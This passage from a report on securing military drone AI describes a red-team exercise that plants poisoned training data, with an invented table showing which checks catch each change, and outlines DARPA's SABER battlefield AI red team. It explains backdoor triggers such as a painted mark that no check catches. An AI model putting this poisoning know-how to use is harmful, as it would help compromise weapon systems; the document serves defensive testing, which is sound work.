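Testers can measure a pipeline's defenses more directly by poisoning a copy of it themselves. They insert altered data that they can later identify, let the usual checks run, and count how much gets through. For the drone, an exercise could go like this:

1. The developer and labelling firm agree to the exercise and copy part of the archive, the labelling project and the registry. A few managers know about it, but the labellers and reviewers don't.
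2. Testers insert 50 examples of each kind of attack and keep a sealed list of their hashes and locations.
3. Staff and software process the data as usual. Testers record what each check catches and how long it takes.
4. The developer trains a separate copy of the model on each group of examples that got through. Testers measure whether a backdoor formed.
5. The team erases the copies and uses the sealed list to confirm that nothing has reached the real archive.

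The results might look like this:

| Planted change | Check most likely to catch it | Caught, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Image replaced after labelling | Hash comparison | 50 |
| Class number edited in the delivered file | Comparison with labellers' original answers | 40 |
| Decoy staged in returned video | Quarantine and a second source | 20 |
| Netted tank labelled "truck" | Voting and expert review | 12 |
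| Painted mark on a correctly labelled truck | None | 0 |

In this invented case, the checks caught 122 of 250 changes, or 49%. That average would mislead an official, because an attacker who knew the pipeline would choose the painted mark. If the checks caught none of 50 marked trucks, the rule of three suggests they would probably catch fewer than 6% of such images in general. Catching 40 of 50 edited class numbers is consistent with a true rate of about 67% to 89%.

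The exercise can also give a rough estimate of how much real tampering there is. Software engineers have used a similar method since the 1970s, planting known bugs to estimate the number of hidden ones. If reviewers catch 40 of the 50 class changes planted for the exercise and also find 8 others, there were probably about 10 others in total, of which 2 remain. This works only if the other changes are as easy to find as the planted ones. A careful attacker's changes would be harder to find, so the true number could be higher.

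Testers can take a model that acquired a backdoor and load it onto a drone at a closed range. The National Academies committee recommends a similar test, in which testers use a simulated backdoor attack to make a model fail and see whether the system monitoring it detects the failure. The planted-poison exercise also covers the earlier stage of the attack, which a white card leaves out, because testers can count how many altered examples got past the checks.

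It still doesn't show how easily an outsider could reach the archive, and testers can plant only attacks they have thought of. It is also expensive, because it requires labellers' time and several training runs. But it seems the most useful substitute for a live attack on the data, because it tests the people and checks that would face a real attacker.

### DARPA's SABER program

In early 2025, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a program to build a specialized red team for battlefield AI. DARPA wanted a team that could attack AI-enabled ground vehicles and aircraft that were close to being fielded, using physical deception, attacks on the model, cyber attack and electronic warfare together.

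Combining these methods in a test is valuable because an enemy would combine them too. It might jam the drone's radio so that the crew can't check a doubtful image, then drive a painted tank past the camera. If an ordinary cyber team tested the radio and a machine-learning team tested the paint, neither would learn how the crew copes with both at once.

Public documents don't make clear which tools SABER has finished, and there seem to be no public figures for how often its attacks succeed. So, although the program shows that the Pentagon saw a need for such a team, it doesn't yet give outsiders evidence about any weapon's security.

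SABER's focus on systems close to fielding also leaves most suppliers out of reach. A test organization could partly make up for this by giving a team like SABER's a drone whose model was backdoored in an exercise that plants poisoned training data. The team would know the trigger and could choose when to use it, just like an enemy who had bribed a data labeller two years earlier.
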